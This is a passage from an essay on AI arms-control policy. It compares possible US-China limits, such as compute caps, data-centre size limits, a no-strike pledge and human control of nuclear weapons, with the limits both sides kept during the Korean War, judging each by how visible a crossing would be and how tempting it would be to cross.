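| Factor of 10 | 2 years | 10²² |
| Factor of 50 | 1.2 years | 4 × 10²⁰ |

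By Epoch AI's best guess, the governments would have to lower the cap to 10²² within two years. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in a week, and satellites could not detect so few. Large data centres would have made the limit easy to monitor at first, but by then it would be almost impossible to check.

The cap itself might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. Developers limited to smaller runs might gain less from such changes. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computation developers used for past innovations, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

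Developers can also get better results from a model without a large new training run. They can let it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the European threshold nor the one in Biden's order covered this. They can also train an existing model further for a particular task, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

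One answer is to keep revising the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can update its threshold without a new vote of the full European Parliament. The United States and China have no shared body that could do this, so they would have to bargain over each revision. Estimates of the yearly factor run from 2 to 60, so each country could find an expert to support the number it preferred. They could agree in advance to cut the cap tenfold every New Year's Day, which is simple enough to become a convention, but the cuts would soon be too large or too small if progress changed speed.

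Some Korean limits were less fixed than a river, but the rule of no atomic weapons did not need revising as the stockpile grew and the bombs became smaller. A cap on the number or size of the bombs would have needed revising, much as a compute threshold does.

### The AI limits that compare best

A limit on AI resembles the Korean limits to the extent that it restricts visible actions rather than how capable a model may be.

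| Possible limit | Would the rival see a crossing? | Temptation to cross | Does the line move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical attacks on each other's data centres | Yes, at once | Low, unless a rival seems close to a decisive lead | No |
| No autonomous ships or aircraft in certain areas | Usually, though not always whether a person is in control | Moderate | No |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably not | Low, unless leaders fear a first strike | Hardly |
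| No new data centres above a certain size | Yes, if they are large | High | Yes, as smaller sites become sufficient |
| A cap on training compute | Only with inspections or good intelligence | High | Yes, quickly |
| No fully automated AI research | Perhaps not in time | Very high | It is blurred from the start |

The closest match to the Yalu is Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. A missile strike on a data centre would be as obvious as a bomb on Antung, and both countries have data centres to lose. Covert computer sabotage might continue below that threshold, much as Soviet pilots kept flying in disguise. The pledge is nearly the opposite of MAIM. It would limit fighting over AI but not AI itself, and it would come under great strain if one side believed the other was about to win permanently.

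Keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas also compares well with the Korean limits, because a boundary at sea doesn't move and a single crossing would rarely decide a war. Human control over nuclear weapons is harder to observe, since neither government can look inside the other's command system. But both have already declared the limit, and neither seems to have much to gain from cheating.

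Limits on developing AI compare least favourably with the Korean limits, because the possible gain from breaking them is large and violations are hard to see. The most promising ones apply to large data centres and the supply of chips, where a rival can still see much of the activity. Convention could help governments settle on a round number for the size of a data centre or a training run. To keep to that number, they would also need inspectors, chip tracking and regular revisions, none of which the Americans and the Chinese needed at the Yalu.
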